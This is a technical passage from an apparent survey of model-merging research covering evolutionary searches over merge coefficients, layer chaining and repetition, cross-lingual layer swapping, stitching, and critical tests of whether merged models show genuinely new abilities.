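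Feng and colleagues compared Model Swarms with 12 baselines on nine datasets, and it scored highest on all nine. On GSM8k, the best parent solved 23.7% of the test problems, fine-tuning on the 200 search examples gave 27.9%, LoraHub gave 35.4% and Model Swarms gave 45.9%. A baseline adapted from the evolutionary method of Akiba and colleagues also reached 35.4%, but this simplified version blended only the two best parents. Model Swarms also solved many questions that every starting adapter had got wrong.

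The reported figures come from the best of 200 to 1,000 complete searches with different settings for the φ's and λ. Feng and colleagues chose the best search by its score on the search set, not the test set. A single search usually scored lower than the reported figures. For three datasets, they also report the average over all searches.

| Dataset | Best parent | Best of 12 baselines | Average search | Selected search |
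|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 53.7 | 56.8 | 55.7 | 58.3 |
| NLGraph (problems about graphs) | 53.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 67.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30.8 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 39.2 |

An average search performed about as well as the best baseline, and much of the advantage came from repeating the search many times. Some of the baselines also had 200 attempts, but each took far less compute than a complete swarm search. This reading is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, who ran the published methods with default settings on a smaller Gemma model and found that the older LoraHub beat Model Swarms on ten of twelve datasets.

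Feng and colleagues also tested how much the variety of the parents matters. They started the search from ten different adapters, five adapters used twice each, two used five times each, or one used ten times. Scores generally rose with variety, and ten different adapters did 35.3% better than ten copies of one. But particles in this search move along the differences between them, so ten identical particles never move, and the 35.3% measures the benefit of being able to search at all. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a search that adds random noise to the weights, so it can move even from a single parent. Ten different parents did 13.6% better than one, which is probably a fairer estimate of the benefit of variety.

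A parent model that does badly on a task can still be useful in a merge for that task. More than half of the winning particles started in the bottom half of the swarm. When Feng and colleagues left out the best parent, a swarm of the other nine still beat that parent by 35.4% on average over four datasets.

The score that guides a swarm can be almost anything, including a rating from another model. Feng and colleagues used such scores to make Gemma's answers longer or shorter, and to improve them on topics that volunteers had chosen. They warn that someone could just as easily search for a merge that produces toxic text.

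### Letting the search choose where to blend

A search with separate coefficients for each layer fixes in advance which groups of weights share a coefficient. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) let the search choose the boundaries between these groups too. Their method, M2N2, keeps an archive of models that starts with the parents. It repeatedly picks two models from the archive, a random mixing ratio and a random split point in the list of weights. If one model makes up 70% of the blend before the split, it makes up 30% after it. The new model enters the archive if it beats the worst one there. Later merges can split already merged models at new points, so the boundaries can become steadily more complex. The blending uses spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

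An archive that simply keeps the highest scorers soon fills up with near-copies of one model, and merging near-copies achieves nothing. M2N2 prevents this by making the models compete for examples. The fitness of a model θ is

fitness(θ) = Σ_j c_j · s(x_j | θ) / z_j

where s(x_j | θ) is the model's score on example x_j, z_j is the total score of the whole archive on that example, and c_j is the amount of fitness available from it. If answers are simply right or wrong, each example is worth one point, which the models that solve it share equally. A problem that ten models can solve gives each of them 0.1, while a problem that only one can solve gives that model a full point. A weak model with a rare skill can therefore survive.

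M2N2 also chooses partners by their complementary strengths. It picks the first parent by fitness, then favours a second parent B with a high value of

Σ_j (c_j / z_j) · max(s(x_j | B) − s(x_j | A), 0)

The sum counts only examples on which B does better than A, and it gives more weight to those that few other models can solve.

Abrantes and colleagues merged an earlier version of WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to act in simulated environments. They tested the results on GSM8k and on WebShop, where a model has to find and buy a product on a simulated website. Every search method could score 1,000 candidates.

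| Model | GSM8k | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| AgentEvol | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| M2N2 without partner choice | 40.34 | 85.75 | 63.04 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 |
| CMA-ES, one coefficient per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

M2N2 had the highest average, but its merged model kept little more than half of WizardMath's maths ability. Partner choice added less than half a point, which is within the variation between runs, although it helped more in a small experiment with handwritten digits.

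The poor result of CMA-ES seems more likely to come from having too few trials than from the fixed boundaries between layers, which is the explanation Abrantes and colleagues give. It had only 1,000 trials to find a good combination of 32 coefficients. Without split points, every model that M2N2 makes from two parents lies on roughly the same arc between them, so M2N2 was in effect searching for a single coefficient, and it still averaged 61.15. CMA-ES could have reached nearly the same merge by setting all 32 of its coefficients to the same value.

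The team also merged four image generators based on SDXL, a diffusion model. One worked with Japanese prompts and the other three mainly with English ones. The search compared generated pictures with 2,000 real photographs, using only Japanese captions as prompts. On FID, where lower is better, the merge scored 13.21, against 18.20 for the Japanese parent and 13.51 for an earlier merge made with CMA-ES. The earlier search optimised FID directly, while M2N2 optimised a different measure. The M2N2 merge also produced similar pictures from Japanese captions and their English translations, with an average similarity of 0.787, compared with 0.701 for the Japanese parent. This ability must have come from the parents, because the search used no English prompts.

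### What the searches of 2026 add

Some newer work creates parents specially for the search. In *Hyper-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems into ten groups by the number of reasoning steps and gave a small language model a very short run of reinforcement learning on each group, producing ten weak parents for a single task. CMA-ES then searched 960 DARE-TIES settings using 600 examples, starting from the best result of a coarse grid. The merge averaged 57.1% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 56.2% for one ordinary reinforcement learning run on slightly more data. A plain average of the ten parents scored 55.6% and the coarse grid alone 55.9%, so tuning the 960 settings added little more than a point to the grid's score. The result fell to 53.6% when the problems were divided at random instead of by difficulty, so the differences between the parents evidently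 mattered more than the tuning of their coefficients.

Other methods change how the search proposes candidates. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on earlier attempts so that it learns to turn poor coefficients into better ones. The best merges from each round become the parents for the next. *EvoGM* was tested by merging ten versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and scoring the results on eight tasks that none of the ten had trained on. With a separate merge for each task, its test scores average 0.419, compared with 0.373 for the best of the ten on each task. A single merge for all eight tasks averages only 0.355, compared with 0.349 for CMA-ES and 0.347 for task arithmetic without any search. Most of the benefit seems to come from tailoring a merge to one task.

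*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) draws two random coefficients for each pair of parent models and scales them to add up to 1. Instead of tuning the coefficients, it relies on selection among the offspring while the set of tasks also evolves.

*Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds pruning to a search like M2N2. Pruning sets small weights to zero so that the other parent's weights can replace them, and the search rewards models with more zeros. A merge of a maths model and a multilingual model scored 79.8% on GSM8k, against 78.0% for particle swarm search. But its multilingual score was 17.0%, below the 18.7% for plain task arithmetic, which uses no search.

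Wang and colleagues wanted to find models that no blend of the parents can produce. Their method, MERGEvolve, first merges the parents, giving better ones more influence. It then tries small random changes to all the weights and moves in the directions that score best. With 200 search examples per task, it had the highest score on nine of twelve datasets, but on GSM8k it scored 44.0%, below Model Swarms at 48.9%. Starting the search from the best single parent instead of the merged model lowered a translation score from 14.1 to 4.3.

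The contribution of the random changes is less clear, because Wang and colleagues did not test their merging step alone. Gu and colleagues argue that a small batch of random changes contains very little information about how to improve a model, because almost every random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any useful one. When they replaced their ten trained parents with random changes, the average score fell from 57.1% to 47.6%. MERGEvolve's published scaling factor of 0.00001 would make the merged model almost identical to the base model, so the merging step presumably used a different value.

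Other work reduces the computation the search needs. *MERGE³* (2025) scores candidates on a small subset of the examples and estimates their scores on the full set with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It assumes that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. This makes the estimate efficient but could mislead a search for new behaviour, since a new ability would break the assumption. According to Crisostomi, the method transferred maths skills into three languages with 10 to 20% higher accuracy than standard merging. Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of the scores to decide what to try next. Song and Zheng report that it can match evolutionary search with far fewer evaluations when the only settings are continuous coefficients.

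### Overfitting to the search set

A search picks the merge with the highest score on a particular set of examples, and part of that score is luck. Suppose 1,000 merges all have a true accuracy of 25% and make their mistakes independently. The highest score would be about 42% on a search set of 70 questions, about 35% on 200 questions, and about 29% on 1,069. Merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows as the search set shrinks.

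MMLU-pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, is an example of the problem. Feng and colleagues had 1,000 test questions for it but only 70 search questions, instead of the usual 200.

| Model | Search set | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten parents | .314 | .206 |
| Best parent | .357 | .231 |
| Model Swarms | .443 | .254 |

Most of Model Swarms' fall from .443 to .254 seems to have come from search questions that happened to be easier than the test questions, rather than from overfitting. The best parent also fell, from .357 to .231. Feng and colleagues had chosen that parent by its score on the search set, so luck may have raised its score a little too. The plain average involved no such choice, and it still fell by 11 points.

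The lead over the best parent is a better guide to overfitting, because both models answered the same questions. It was 8.6 points, or just six questions, on the search set and 2.3 points on the test. The search-set lead was almost four times the test lead, which was too small to be statistically significant. These figures don't show that the search made the model worse, or that it overfits as badly on other tasks. On GSM8k, with 200 search examples, the lead was 17.5 points on the search set and 22.2 on the test.

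Jiang and colleagues had a worse result on MMLU-pro. EvoGM scored .429 on the search set, the highest of any method, but .224 on the test, slightly below the best parent's .232. The search questions were again easier than the test questions, since the unmerged base model fell from .271 to .207. All these search scores are multiples of 1/70, so this search set probably had 70 questions as well.

A large search set can also give misleading scores if the parent models have already trained on it. This is why Akiba and colleagues avoided GSM8k's training problems. Abrantes and colleagues did use them, so their search may have overestimated how much of WizardMath's skill each merge had kept. Public leaderboards carry a similar risk. Akiba and colleagues describe Automerger, a project that repeatedly merges two random models from a leaderboard's top 20. They predict its successful merges will overfit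 the leaderboard's tests, because those tests have become the search set.

Two of the newer methods include simple precautions against lucky scores. Zhang and colleagues draw new search examples each time, so a merge cannot keep scoring well just because it suits one fixed set. Gu and colleagues return the centre of the final CMA-ES search distribution instead of the highest-scoring candidate, so the result depends less on any single score.

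## Chaining layers from different models

Layer chaining passes data through whole layers taken from different parent models, leaving the weights inside each layer unchanged. It can produce models that blending cannot, including ones with more layers than any parent. Chains put together by guesswork often perform badly. A search can find chains that outperform their parents, though so far by less than blending does. Chaining is more reliable when every layer stays at its original depth, for example when replacing the first and last few layers of a maths model with those of a model trained on Swahili.

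### When a token changes models

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Mistral-7B. Each layer computes an update F(x) from the list x and passes x + F(x) to the next layer. Because all the layers accept and return lists of the same length, a program can send the output of layer 12 in parent A to layer 20 in parent B, and the calculation will run without an error.

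The result may still be useless. In training, layer 20 received only lists that had passed through parent B's first 19 layers. A list from layer 12 of parent A lacks the updates that layers 13 to 19 would have added, and its numbers may be larger or smaller than usual. If the parents diverged during fine-tuning, the same position in the list may carry different information in each. Layer 20 then computes a poor update, and the layers after it receive inputs even less like those they were trained on.

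*Represented but misread* (2026) describes chains that avoid most of these problems. Each one joined the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its own fine-tuned version, or the reverse, without skipping or repeating a layer. All of them wrote fluent text. Their perplexity was between 6.0 and 6.7 for a model called Apertus and between 8.2 and 9.4 for OLMo 2. (A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones.)

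Changing a layer's depth seems to do more harm. In early tests by Akiba and colleagues, even swapping two neighbouring layers within one language model made it worse.

### Searching for a route

Akiba and colleagues, whose blended model for Japanese maths problems is described in the previous section, also searched for ways to chain layers from different models. Two parent models with 32 layers each have 64 layers in total. If a chain is built in 60 steps, and each step can use any of those layers or none, there are 65⁶⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹⁰⁹.

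To shrink this number, they laid out all of parent A's layers in order, followed by all of parent B's, and repeated the whole sequence three times. That gives 64 × 3 = 192 slots, each of which the search can switch on or off, so there are 2¹⁹² possible routes, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. The layout also limits backward jumps, which had worked badly in early tests. With two parents of three layers each and two repetitions, for example, the slots would be

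A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3

Switching on the first, second, fifth, sixth and ninth slots gives the route A1 → A2 → B2 → B3 → A3. Parent A always supplies the first and last layers, as well as the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back.

The search also sets a scaling factor W_ij for each jump from layer i to layer j. If layer j was trained on inputs half as large as those it now receives, a factor of 0.5 corrects this. With 64 layers there are up to 4,096 factors. Akiba and colleagues fixed the factor at 1 wherever a layer follows its usual predecessor, so that scaling could not improve an unbroken run of layers from one parent model.

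The team used CMA-ES, as it had for blending, to adjust the switches and factors together. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates, scoring them on batches of 200 problems. If each candidate was scored on one batch, the search required about 2.6 million answers, more than twice as many as the blending search. The team held back 200 of its 1,069 search problems and kept the version that did best on those 200.

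| Model | Weights | Maths in Japanese (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel (English maths) | 7 billion | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 7 billion | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Hand-made stack of these two | 9 billion | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| Chain of these two, found by search | 10 billion | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Blend of three parents | 7 billion | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Blend chained with Shisa Gamma | 10 billion | 55.2 | 66.2 |

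The search helped, since the hand-made stack solved none of the problems. But the chain solved 16 more of the 250 problems than Abel, and some of that lead may be luck, because Akiba and colleagues tried every pairing and order of the parents and reported the best one. Fine-tuning Abel on the problems used in the search had done better than the chain, at 40.0%. The chain's general Japanese is also worse than either parent's.

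Chaining the blend with Shisa Gamma solved eight more problems than the blend alone, a difference well within the margin of error. It also made the model about 40% larger and lowered its general Japanese score by four points. For Japanese questions about pictures, adding a chain to the blend raised the score from 19.7 to 20.4 on one test and lowered it from 51.2 to 47.6 on another, which had only 50 questions.

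### Scale and order

Akiba and colleagues repeated the experiment with two parents of 13 billion weights. The blend scored 31.2% on the maths problems, and chaining it with the Japanese parent raised this to 34.0%. A chain without scaling factors scored only 26.4%, less than the blend alone. That chain also had fewer layers (19 billion weights against 21 billion), so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. In the smaller chain from the earlier experiment, setting every factor to 1 while keeping the route fixed reduced performance by more than 20%.

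The order of the parents also matters, although the paper is inconsistent about which order is better. In its results table, a chain that began with the Japanese model scored 12.8% and one that began with the maths model scored 23.2%, but the text says that putting the maths model first did worse. The table is probably right, because the paper's diagram of the better chain shows maths layers at the start.

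The difference seems to come from how the search begins. It starts close to a complete copy of parent A, because a random stack of layers would usually produce nonsense, but it may then never get far from parent A. The chain that began with the Japanese model scored almost the same as that model alone (12.8% against 13.2%), and in general Japanese ability each chain stayed within about two points of its first parent.

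Scaling stops working when one of the parents has had much longer fine-tuning. Suppose a layer in parent A outputs (1, 2, 3) and the next layer on the route, in parent B, needs an input close to (2.1, 3.9, 6.2). Doubling the output gives (2, 4, 6), which is close enough. But if long fine-tuning has changed the needed input to (6, 2, 4), no single factor can produce it. Akiba and colleagues suspect that long fine-tuning reorders the numbers in this way, much as separately trained networks have their units in different orders. A complete reordering seems unlikely, since fine-tuning changes weights gradually, but smaller changes could cause the same problem, because a scaling factor changes all the numbers in a list by the same proportion.

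### Why the searched chains improved

One of the two explanations Akiba and colleagues offer for the gains is that the search removes layers that harm the task. The better 13-billion chain skipped layer 30 of its maths parent, and deleting only that layer from the parent raised its score from 8.0% to 10%. This is only five more problems out of 250 and explains little of the rise to 23.2%.

The other explanation is that the chain adds layers that the maths parent lacked. On some problems that only the chain got right, the parent had reasoned correctly but answered in English, which counted as a failure. The added Japanese layers shifted the output towards Japanese words. On other problems, the parent had reasoned in Japanese but misunderstood the question or made a mistake, and the chain did not.

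Correcting the language of an answer is useful, but a much smaller achievement than learning to solve the problem. Akiba and colleagues don't report how many of the gains came from each.

### Frankenmerges

Hobbyists were stacking layers by hand before anyone published a search for good routes. They called the results frankenmerges. The best known, Goliath-120b (November 2023), alternates blocks of layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. The blocks overlap in depth, so a token often leaves a later layer of one model and enters an earlier layer of the other. The model card *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes a similar stack of 137 layers, made from two 80-layer models.

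The recipes came from trial and error. In *Details of all the merge attempts until this one*, one hobbyist recommends jumping back by no more than half a block, because quality drops quickly when a layer runs more than twice. In *Downscaling the `Q_q` and `W_k` matrices for repeated layers in franken-merges*, another hobbyist, jukofyork, suggested multiplying the query and key weights of repeated layers by 0.707, which halves the attention scores because they depend on the product of the two. This method resembles the scaling factors of Akiba and colleagues but applies inside the layer.

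### Repeating a model's own layers

A frankenmerge mixes two models and also makes the network deeper. Repeating layers of a single model tests the effect of depth alone.

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, the blogger dnhkng tested repeating layers in the 64-layer model Qwen3.5-27B. An earlier experiment, which repeated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, had produced the top model on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024. This time, dnhkng tested every block of consecutive layers and thousands of combinations of blocks, scoring each from 0 to 1 on a set of 16 arithmetic questions and again on a set of 16 questions about people's emotions.

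The best combination raised the two scores by a total of 0.24. The blogger then retested 397 leading candidates on 259 questions, and the largest total gain was 0.13. The questions about emotions contributed 0.10 of that and arithmetic 0.03. Overfitting to the 32 search questions probably caused some of the drop. Simple blocks from the middle of the network gave the best results for their size, and repeating layer 33 alone achieved most of the gain.

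*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Repeating or removing a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6 ruined the model's accuracy, while repeating a well-chosen block in the middle slightly improved it. The first layers seem to turn text into an internal description, the middle layers to refine it, and the last layers to turn it back into words. A middle layer's output resembles its input, so running it again does less damage.

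However, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, report that duplicating the first layers once or twice often helps. They duplicated only the attention part of each layer, which may explain the difference.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain why plain repetition usually makes a model worse. The layers after a repeated block expect its update once, and plain repetition gives them roughly twice as much. Their remedy is to run the block K times but add only a fraction of each update:

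x ← x + (1/K) F(x)

Suppose x is a single number, 10, and the block increases its input by 40%. One normal pass gives 14 and two give 19.6. Two half-steps, each adding 20%, give 12 and then 14.4, which is close to the 14 that the later layers were trained on.

In one of their tests, six plain passes lowered average accuracy on 16 tasks by almost 18 points. The fractional method gained up to 2.6 points on individual benchmarks. The most convincing test applied settings fixed in advance to a model with 30 billion weights, and all eight accuracy scores rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports modest but consistent gains from repeating layers and blending the results.

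Repeating layers saves memory because the same weights are used twice, but it takes more computation for every token. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) examined whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Repeating 9 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B increases the computation per token by 25%. Without any additional training, this raised accuracy from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on a harder maths test, but neither gain was statistically significant. Qwen3-14B, which takes about 1.3 times as long to run as the looped model, did significantly better on the harder test.

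Sukthanker and Cameron also trained models to use their loops after pre-training. Only the smallest, with 0.8 billion weights, beat both an identically trained model without a loop and the best other use of the same computation. Both comparisons would also be a good test for chains of different models, since the chains of Akiba and colleagues also need more computation to run than the models they were built from.

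Another option is to choose a different route through the layers for each question. Westerhoff and colleagues re-examined Polar, a system that does this by skipping some layers and repeating others. A search that could check its answers found routes that corrected many of a model's mistakes, but undoing a single change to the route usually brought the mistake back. Choosing a route without knowing the answer was much harder. In their own set-up, the trained predictor ranked the ordinary route first on every model. In Polar's original set-up, the predictor improved results, but only by fixing the format of the answers, and using one fixed route for all questions did that better.

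### Swapping the outer layers for another language

If the outer layers handle language and the middle layers do most of the reasoning, replacing a maths model's outer layers with those of a model trained in Swahili could allow it to work in Swahili. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned some copies on maths problems in English and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

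The researchers compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and found that the maths experts had changed mostly in the second half of the network, while the language experts had changed most near the input and output. When the researchers reset the first five and last two layers of the maths experts to their original values, the experts kept their improved maths. Those layers could therefore be replaced with layers from the language expert.

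The merged model takes three to five layers at the bottom and up to two at the top from the language expert, and the rest from the maths expert. Every layer keeps its original depth, so the model is no larger than its parents. Pinkney and Adler had divided image generators by layer in a similar way.

The table gives the average percentage of maths problems solved in each language. Weight averaging used the best settings tried, while layer swapping used its default settings.

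| Language | Base model | Language expert | Maths expert | Averaged weights | Layer swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

Swapping layers helped in Swahili and Telugu, but in Bengali and Japanese the maths expert did better on its own. With the best settings for each language, swapping did slightly better than the maths expert in Bengali (38.7%) but still worse in Japanese (40.1%). Bandarkar and colleagues note that the base model was already fairly good at Japanese maths and that their Japanese experts were weak. A language expert can add little if the maths expert already understands the language.

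For Swahili, they also fine-tuned models on the maths and language data together. These averaged 32.1%, practically the same as the swapped models. The best swapped model scored 36.4% and the best jointly trained one 32.8%, but there were nine swapped models and only three jointly trained ones, so swapping had more chances of a lucky result.

Bandarkar and colleagues expected problems where layers from different experts meet, so they added a transition zone of averaged layers between them, but it made no significant difference. They had fine-tuned the experts briefly, on 30,000 to 40,000 examples, so their weights had probably not diverged much. They think longer training would make the zone necessary, which is consistent with scaling factors failing after long fine-tuning.

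A follow-up paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025), tested four models of 7 or 8 billion weights in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Layer swapping did best, averaging 21.5%, compared with 20.4% for joint training, 20.3% for the language experts and 19.0% for the unmodified models. The gains are small, partly because the models had already been extensively fine-tuned.

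Training every layer of each expert and then discarding some worked better than two more coordinated methods, contrary to what Bandarkar and Peng had expected. The first method trained only the layers that each expert would contribute and froze the rest, which seems less wasteful. It scored 20.4%. The second trained one model on both sets of data, alternating so that maths examples changed only the maths layers and language examples only the language layers. It scored 21.0%. Their explanation is that the extra layers help training find good changes for the layers that matter, even if the extra layers are later discarded. They also suggest that brief fine-tuning changes each layer in a nearly linear way, so layers from different experts still fit together.

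### Training a connecting layer

Stitching methods add a small connecting layer at the jump and train it while both parents stay frozen. In the simplest case it computes

T(x) = Mx + b

where M is a table of weights and b a list of numbers. For lists of 4,096 numbers, M has almost 17 million entries, whereas the chains of Akiba and colleagues had one scaling factor per jump. A full table can reorder and recombine the numbers as well as rescale them. It can also connect models whose lists have different lengths. The price is that it needs gradient training and data, so stitching is not merging in the strict sense.

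*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) joined language models of different sizes from the same family. It matched a layer in one model with the layer in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own, then learned a map between the two. A computation could then start in one model and finish in the other, and the next-token predictions were nearly as good as the original model's. Models trained on the same data apparently develop features similar enough for a simple map to translate between them.

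Where the models are joined still matters. *KLAS* (2026) joined the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B to the later layers of the 3B version. It estimated which token each layer would predict next, and joined the models where their predictions were most alike. On a test of truthful answers, a stitched model with 1.4 billion weights scored 0.593 for word overlap with the reference answers. A model with 1.6 billion weights, built with an older method that chose the position by counting layers, scored 0.576.

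Training the layer that connects the models makes any improvement harder to interpret, because that layer might have learned part of the task. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) checks for this by inserting the same kind of layer at the same position in each parent alone and training it. If a stitched model does no better than these controls, its improvement may come entirely from the extra layer.

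## Testing whether a merged model's behaviour is new

A merged model can solve problems that its parents got wrong without having any ability they lacked. A parent may have been able to solve the problem but answered in the wrong format or language, or failed on the one attempt it was allowed. The merged model may also have been right by chance. Few experiments rule out all these explanations. The better experiments suggest that merging can combine two skills in one task, though often no better than joint training does, and that combining three is harder.

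### What a claim of new behaviour needs

A merged model's behaviour counts as new only if the parents fail a fair test of it. A language model's performance can depend on small details of wording. Feng and colleagues asked models the same questions in ten slightly different versions, and the answers varied much less after their Model Swarms search than before it. A parent that fails on one wording may well succeed on another, so a fair test uses several wordings. It also gives the parents worked examples of the required format.

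The parent models should also get more than one attempt at each problem. Suppose a parent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try. It will usually fail if it gets only one try, but in 100 tries it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. If merging raises the 5% to 60%, that is very useful, but the merge has made an existing ability more reliable (researchers say it has "elicited" the ability) rather than created a new one. Repeated tries are informative only when the answer is hard to guess, because a hundred random answers to a multiple-choice question will almost certainly include the right one.

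Comparing a merged model with its base model and with a model trained on all the parents' data together helps to show where an ability came from. Fine-tuning can damage the base model's skills, so a merge that beats its parents may only have recovered a skill the base already had. If the jointly trained model succeeds where the merge fails, the data contained what the task needs and merging lost it.

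The Japanese maths merge of Akiba and colleagues does not show a new ability in maths. One of its parents, WizardMath, could already solve most such problems in English, but the test did not count answers reasoned in English. In a fairer comparison, the Japanese parent would translate each problem into English, WizardMath would solve it, and the Japanese parent would translate the solution back. If the parents together matched the merge's 52%, the merge would be a more convenient way to use existing abilities. It would still be a combination in the sense used earlier, and Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) also say in *LoRA Soups* that the task can be seen as composing skills.

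### Problems that every starting model failed

Feng and colleagues make a stronger claim for Model Swarms. They report that the search solved 44.8% of the problems that had been "impossible" for all the initial models. To get this number, they sorted questions into four levels, according to whether none of the models in the pool answered correctly, fewer than half did, more than half did, or all did. They did this before and after the search and calculated

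C-emerge = (questions that rose from "none" to any higher level) / (all questions that started at "none")

The result ranged from 36.0% to 53.5% on four datasets, averaging 44.8%. A question counts as solved if at least one model in the pool gets it right after the search, so these figures don't describe the single best model the search returns.

This makes the measure very sensitive to guessing. If ten models guess independently on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or 94%. With 20 independent guessers, the number of models in the full swarm, the chance is 99.7%.

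| Options per question | One guess | Two guesses | Ten guesses | Twenty guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 44% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 65% | 88% |

How much guessing to allow for depends on the dataset. Among the nine that Feng and colleagues used for single tasks, MMLU and HellaSwag have four options per question and MMLU-pro has up to ten, while GSM8k requires a numerical answer. A lucky guess is unlikely on GSM8k, but the chance that at least one model solves a problem still grows with the size of the pool. If each of ten models had an independent 5% chance of solving a hard problem, at least one would solve it about 40% of the time.

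These models don't guess independently, because they all came from Gemma-7B and share many mistakes. The search also moves them towards the same good positions, which probably makes their answers more alike. If every model in the pool switched to the same new guess on a four-option question, they would be right 25% of the time, but they would never be right if they all repeated their old answers. The questions counted are also a biased sample, because a question that every model got wrong is likely to have a tempting wrong answer.

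The expected figure for models that had changed without improving could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 94%, and the reported 44.8% is well within that range. Two independent guesses on a four-option question would produce 44%.

Researchers could settle this with a control that randomly changes each starting model's weights by about as much as the search did, but without selecting for better scores. If C-emerge for the resulting pool also came to about 45%, the search would deserve no credit for those problems. A second useful control is to sample many answers from the original models and count how many of the "impossible" problems they solve. Reporting the final model's own score on these problems would also help, since a single model's score is easy to compare with chance.

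The best model produced by Model Swarms solved nearly twice as many GSM8k problems as the best parent, which guessing can't explain. But Feng and colleagues describe the method as adapting models through the expertise they already have, not as teaching them new information. When they tried using the search to minimise perplexity, as a rough test of memorising unfamiliar text, it could not reliably reduce it.

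They also ran a small test of combining skills. They searched for a model that was good at both MMLU's exam questions and NLGraph's graph problems, then tried it on Knowledge Crosswords, where each question requires connecting several facts. They report that searching for both skills together helped. This is a better kind of evidence than C-emerge because they named in advance the two skills that the new task should need.

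### Familiar parts in unfamiliar pairings

Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on the same principle in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*. They used DomainNet, a collection of 586,000 pictures of 345 kinds of object. The objects fall into 24 categories, and the pictures come in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. They fine-tuned 24 copies of CLIP, each on one category in one style, such as quick drawings of fruit or photographs of birds. They then merged the copies and tested the result on the other 120 pairings of category and style, such as photographs of fruit.

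They did the same with image generators, training 24 LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 2.1. For language they used mT5, a multilingual model, and trained five experts, each on one task in one language:

- answering questions in English;
- judging whether one sentence follows from another in Arabic;
- summarising in Thai;
- telling word senses apart in German;
- deciding whether a text answers a question in Korean.

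The merged model then had to do these tasks in other languages, for example summarising in Korean.

Tam and colleagues compared eight merging methods. Five have come up already: plain averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, DARE and TIES. The other three need statistics from the parents' data. Fisher merging gives more influence to the parent whose predictions depend more on a particular weight:

θ_merged = (F_A θ_A + F_B θ_B) / (F_A + F_B)

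F measures that dependence. If a weight is 0.2 in parent A with F = 9 and 0.6 in parent B with F = 1, the merged weight is 0.24, while a plain average would be 0.4. RegMean chooses each layer's weights to bring the layer's outputs as close as possible to those of the parents' layers on the parents' own data. MaTS extends both ideas and solves for the weights step by step.

The table gives scores on the pairings that the parents had trained on ("old") and on the unseen ones ("new"). For classification, the score is accuracy in per cent. For generation, it measures how well the picture matches its caption, and for language, it is the average of each task's usual score.

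| Model | Classification, old | new | Generation, old | new | Language, old | new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 31.8 | 31.6 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Joint training | 78.6 | 55.0 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 68.1 | 18.8 |
| Plain average | 63.2 | 60.7 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 41.4 | 16.3 |
| SLERP | 63.1 | 60.7 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.8 | 59.6 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 44.7 | 18.1 |
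| DARE | 62.9 | 59.6 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 44.8 | 18.1 |
| TIES | 63.2 | 60.7 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 47.6 | 17.5 |
| Fisher merging | 63.5 | 60.5 | 32.9 | 32.8 | 26.7 | 24.8 |
| RegMean | 66.2 | 61.5 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| MaTS | 66.4 | 61.5 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 52.6 | 15.8 |

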